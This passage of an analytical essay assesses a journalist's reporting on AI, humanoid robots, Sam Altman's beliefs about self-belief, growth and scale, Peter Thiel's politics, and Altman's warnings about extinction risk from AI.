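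Rogers's tone has changed a good deal since 2023, when he called chatbots lying dumbasses. He now writes that robots are "starting to act like robot servants", and he credits language models with carrying what they learn from one setting to another, a large part of what people mean by intelligence. The change may owe something to the format, since a reported article for Scientific American leaves less room for insults than an essay for Insider. He is still sceptical about the money. He calls Morgan Stanley's projection of a humanoid market worth more than $5 trillion by 2050 bullish, and remarks that a fortune depends on "machines that still struggle with everyday chores". That description was fair in September 2026 but may date quickly, since eight weeks later Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a successor with better dexterity and reliability.

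### Preprints, experts and missing numbers

Both of the studies that Rogers relied on in 2023 were preprints, so reviewers could still find serious mistakes in them. Both passed peer review. Chang and colleagues published their study that December at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, and the Stanford experiments on persuasion were also accepted. The weaknesses in Rogers's articles come from how he used the findings, which reviewers of the original papers could not have prevented. He left out how small the Stanford effects were, and he inferred a personality from a list of novels.

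Rogers tends to leave out such numbers. He also says that DeepMind's robot can change a lightbulb, but doesn't say how often it fails. Both omissions make the machine seem more capable than it was, which is odd for a writer known for his scepticism about AI.

Rogers's choice of experts matters more than their number. For the con-artist essay, he interviewed two academics with no stake in chatbots, and he printed Duncan Watts's doubts about research on explanations even though they weakened his case. In the robotics article, his explanations of why handling objects is hard and why older robots were so limited come from Rao and Parada, who both work for DeepMind. Parada had also written the company's announcement of the system, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). A company's employees are the right people to ask how its system works, but not how well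 it works or how soon it will improve.

Specialists outside the company disagree about that last question. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) argues that robots have far less data to learn from than language models do, so developers should also use conventional engineering to make up the difference. If he is right, DeepMind can't count on repeating the success of language models just by collecting more data. Goldberg, who teaches at Berkeley, has a commercial interest in the robotics company Ambi, but he doesn't depend on DeepMind's method being right.

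## What Rogers says tech leaders believe

Rogers based "The mind of Sam Altman" on hundreds of thousands of words that Altman had written and about 40 hours of interviews. Altman declined an offer to discuss Rogers's observations. Rogers concludes that Altman preaches certainty in oneself and the power of scale, and treats growth as proof that an idea was right. He argues that Altman would reshape society for AI without knowing what AI is for.

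The method has the advantage that anyone can look up the same posts, but Altman writes to persuade. Before he ran OpenAI, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, and many of his posts are advice to founders. In *How To Be Successful*, he tells them that all great careers become sales jobs to some degree, that written communication is worth the effort, and that the best way to sell something is to believe in it. His posts are therefore good evidence of what he preaches, as Rogers puts it, but weaker evidence of what is in his mind, as the headline puts it.

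### Self-belief and being right

The first belief appears in Altman's *How To Be Successful*. One of its 13 pieces of advice is to have almost too much self-belief, because the most successful people Altman knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion". He recalls how absolutely certain Elon Musk looked when talking about sending rockets to Mars, and took that look as his benchmark for conviction.

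Altman draws this lesson from people who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 founders are confident to the point of delusion and 10 of them get rich. Someone who studies only those 10 will see that they were all confident but won't learn whether confidence helped. Altman had watched thousands of founders, so he was better placed than most people to compare those who succeeded with those who failed, but he doesn't report a comparison.

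Altman qualifies this advice by saying that self-belief must be balanced with self-awareness, and that he now tries to assume criticism is true before deciding whether to act on it. He also tells founders to find quick ways to test their ideas. "Certainty" is too strong a word for this, because he wants people to act boldly on an idea and keep checking it.

Altman takes up the same question in *The Strength of Being Misunderstood*, a short post prompted by a founder who wanted to stop caring what other people think. Altman replies that the most impressive people he knows do care, but about what people will think over a very long time. They accept that newspapers may get their story wrong as long as the history books get it right. He concludes that being widely misunderstood helps, "as long as you are right".

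Taken literally, those words count against Rogers, because they make the benefit of being unpopular depend on being correct. Altman was blunter in Stanford eCorner's *When to Be Contrarian* (2024). He told students that the most important thing is to be right and that "the group is usually right". He gave the example of someone who has predicted 17 of the last two recessions and was therefore wrong 15 times.

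But the condition doesn't help a founder much when deciding, because founders who are right and founders who are deluded will both think they meet it, and no one can tell them apart until later. In the meantime, Altman advises them to learn to trust their own intuition, and to trust it more as good results accumulate. That is sensible if the next problem resembles the earlier ones. It also means judging who was right by who succeeded, which is close to what Rogers says.

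### Growth as proof

Altman considers growth early when he thinks about products. In *Sora update #1*, Altman (2025) wrote in October 2025 about a video app that OpenAI had launched days before. He said people were making far more videos than the company had expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would have to "somehow make money" from them. That January he had listed the rise from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million among the company's achievements, and had written that many naysayers had become true believers. He had put the principle in general terms in December 2023, when he included "Outcomes are what count; don't let good process excuse bad results" in a list of lessons.

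Clifford held almost the opposite view about belief, since he thought his shipowner was guilty even if the ship arrived. Altman is giving advice about running a company, where results do matter more than procedure, but he reasons in a similar way about AI. In January 2025 he admitted that talk of superintelligence sounded like science fiction and somewhat crazy, and answered that OpenAI had been in that position before. Having been right about one surprising thing is some evidence of good judgment, but the next claim still needs its own evidence.

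His record outside AI shows why. In July 2022 he wrote that Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested, was on pace to get more energy out of a fusion reaction in 2024 than it put in. He also expected it to resolve every question needed to design a mass-produced generator, but by the end of 2024 it had done neither.

Rogers's claim is still too sweeping, because Altman doesn't accept all growth as proof. In June 2025 he described social media feeds as misaligned AI, even though few products have grown faster. He said their algorithms keep people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. He also promised that if most Sora users, looking back over six months, didn't feel it had improved their lives, he would change it, and close it if that failed. Both statements came after Rogers's article, so he could not have considered them.

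### The arithmetic of scale

Altman's faith in scale also has a technical basis. In September 2024 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, gets better at helping people solve hard problems as it gets more computing power and data. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, he said it did so "to a shocking degree of precision".

In February 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $10 billion to $100 billion adds only as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion. He also observed that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, takes about five years to produce a tenfold improvement.

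To show that the spending is worthwhile, Altman needs a third observation, that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Suppose each step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. Returns grow faster than costs if each step makes AI 20 times as valuable, but costs eventually overtake returns if each step makes it only five times as valuable. Researchers have measured the scaling laws behind the first observation over many orders of magnitude. Altman offers no measurement for the third, but says that because of it he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

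The technical bet has gone well since Rogers wrote, and AI models now help to prove famous conjectures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years, and a new model from Anthropic beat that trend in November. Google attributed the above-trend score of one of its models partly to more computing power, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

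This took both new ideas and a belief in scale. Altman himself credits a small group at OpenAI with the ideas behind models that reason through a problem before answering. Two members of that group, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had earlier scaled up reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful attempts, when the conventional wisdom was that it didn't scale.

It is less clear whether the value will keep up with the cost. Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the company still made an operating loss, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

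### "A few thousand days"

Altman's best-known forecast is more cautious than it sounds, because he gave the date only as a possibility. In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer, but that he was confident of getting there.

Stating the forecast in days makes the wait seem shorter. 2,000 days from the date of the essay is 16 March 2030, and 3,000 days is 10 December 2032. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, pointed out that 5,000 days is almost 14 years, which would take the forecast to 2038. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026, so it is too early to say that Altman was wrong.

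Altman soon became more confident. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he broadly defines as a system that can handle complex problems in many fields at a human level. In June he declared that "the takeoff has started". He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to produce novel insights, and it did.

### What the AI is for

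Altman's own account of OpenAI is good evidence for Rogers's charge that Altman doesn't know what AI is for. In May 2024 Altman wrote that the founders had expected to build AI and use it to benefit the world, but that it now looked as though OpenAI would build the AI and other people would work out what to do with it. Eight months later he said the company had begun with no idea what it would become and still only "sort of" knew.

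Altman had invested in start-ups in much the same spirit. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, he said his firm's only job was to find the most talented people and bet on them, trusting that they would drift towards the right ideas.

Altman could reply that this is normal for a general-purpose technology. He compares AI to the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy. Nobody thinks the transistor's inventors should have had to foresee the mobile phone. Altman also names uses for AI, including curing diseases, tutoring every student and speeding up science, so Rogers's complaint can't be that he has none in mind.

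The objection has more force against what Altman asks of everyone else. The inventors of the transistor didn't ask for much of the electricity supply before anyone had found a use for the transistor. In September 2025 Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That would add 52 gigawatts a year, about a tenth of the average power the United States uses. He argued that with 10 gigawatts AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer, or maybe how to tutor every student on earth. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. People who might lose their jobs or pay more for power have reason to want a more definite answer, even if the inventor of a general tool can't give a complete one.

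Rogers also considers Altman's taste in science fiction, and he has reason to. In a 2024 post, Altman praised ChatGPT's voice mode because it felt "like AI from the movies". An image from a film can help an engineer design a good product, and may have done so here, but it doesn't show that society needs the product.

### Peter Thiel and the turn to the right

Rogers looked for the ideas behind Silicon Valley's politics as well as its products. Roush mentions, without naming it, an article in which Rogers linked the industry's recent rightward shift to the thinking of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. It is probably "From DEI to DOGE: how Peter Thiel foresaw the future", which appeared early in Donald Trump's second term. DEI refers to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and DOGE was Musk's operation to cut the federal government.

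In the article's opening, which The Jackpot's *From DEI to DOGE* reproduces, Rogers sees a political vision of Thiel's behind the administration's chaotic first month. He grants that Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, supplied the blueprint and that Musk was attacking the federal workforce as he had attacked Twitter's. But he writes that "Thielism predates all that" and dates it to 2009. According to Rogers, Thiel thought the world's most important job was to find "an escape from politics in all its forms".

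In the 2009 essay "The Education of a Libertarian", Thiel called this the great task for libertarians, which is a narrower claim. He hoped technology would provide a way out through the internet, outer space or new settlements at sea. In 2025 his associates instead joined the government. Dismantling agencies from the inside is arguably also an escape from politics, since it leaves voters with less to decide, but Thiel did not foresee that route in the passage.

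An idea that came first may not have caused what followed, though there is some evidence of influence here. Thiel and David Sacks wrote a book against campus diversity policies in the 1990s, and Sacks later became Trump's adviser on AI. Thiel also employed J.D. Vance and paid for much of his Senate campaign. But other technology leaders had simpler motives, such as resentment of antitrust cases and the hope of lighter regulation. Several, including Altman, gave money to Trump's inauguration only after he had won, which seems more like prudence than conversion to a philosophy.

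Altman does share some of Thiel's ideas, though more clearly about how to succeed in business than about government. Thiel read drafts of *How To Be Successful*, in which Altman warns against the "mimetic trap" of copying what others want. The term comes from the philosopher René Girard, whom Thiel has long promoted. But in a note to the same post, Altman supports a basic income and says he owes his position to incredible luck. In 2025 he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour might need early intervention, which would require engaging in politics rather than escaping it.

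### Existential risk and Altman's warnings

Rogers appears to have written no essay on existential risk from AI, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now), or effective altruism (a movement to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning). In the Altman profile, he briefly mentions Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but he doesn't discuss Altman's own warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

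Leaving longtermism out of a portrait of Altman is easy to defend. Longtermists argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent the lives of all future generations. Altman doesn't rely on that argument in his long 2025 posts, which are mostly about the next ten years. People also don't need that argument to fear extinction, because the deaths of everyone alive today would be reason enough.

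The warnings are a more serious omission, because they predate OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI that December. In April 2023 he told the interviewer in *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* about a dangerous AI the company had built and would never release, and later said that his employees often lost sleep over what they might release one day. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

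These warnings do not fit neatly with the man Rogers describes. Someone who treats growth as proof that an idea is right should not also think the idea might kill everyone if it grows enough. Rogers could answer that both attitudes come from a belief in scale, since only someone who expects AI to become immensely powerful would fear it so much. A warning can also advertise a product's power, but Altman was giving this warning before he had an AI product to sell.

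Rogers could also have used the warnings to show a weakness in Altman's advice to founders. Altman tells them to look for bets that lose 1 if they fail and make 100 if they work. Such a bet is worth taking if the chance of success is above 1 in 101, and a founder who loses can try again, which nobody can do after extinction. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, learn from experience and give society time to adapt. That works for mistakes people survive, and it may reveal some dangers while they are still small, but it offers no protection if the first serious mistake causes extinction.

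Rogers has a partial excuse, because by the time of the profile Altman had begun to write more about abundance than about catastrophe, and he didn't mention extinction in any of his long posts of 2025. But in June 2025 Altman still put solving alignment ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He defines alignment as getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term.

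In September 2026 Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of frontier AI, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a portrait of a man who believes in growth above all, though a company gives up much less by supporting a slowdown for everyone than by slowing down alone.
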